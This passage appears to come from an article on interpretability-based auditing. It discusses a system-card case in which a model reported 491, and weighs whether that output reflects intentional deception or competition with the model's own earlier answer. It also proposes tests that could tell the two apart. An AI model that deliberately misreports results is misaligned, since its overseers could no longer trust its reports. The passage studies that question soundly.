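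The case also shows why an auditor needs more than correct predictions of the output. Deception and competition between two answers both explain the output of 491, but they lead us to expect different behaviour elsewhere. If the cause is competition, the model should report a surprising result correctly when it has no answer of its own, such as when a tool looks up a number the model couldn't know, whereas a model that intends to deceive might misreport that result too.

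Anthropic used attribution graphs as one of several tools in the assessment, and only on selected conversations. The system card doesn't describe an intervention to test this graph, such as suppressing the features for the model's earlier answer to see whether the model would then report 492.
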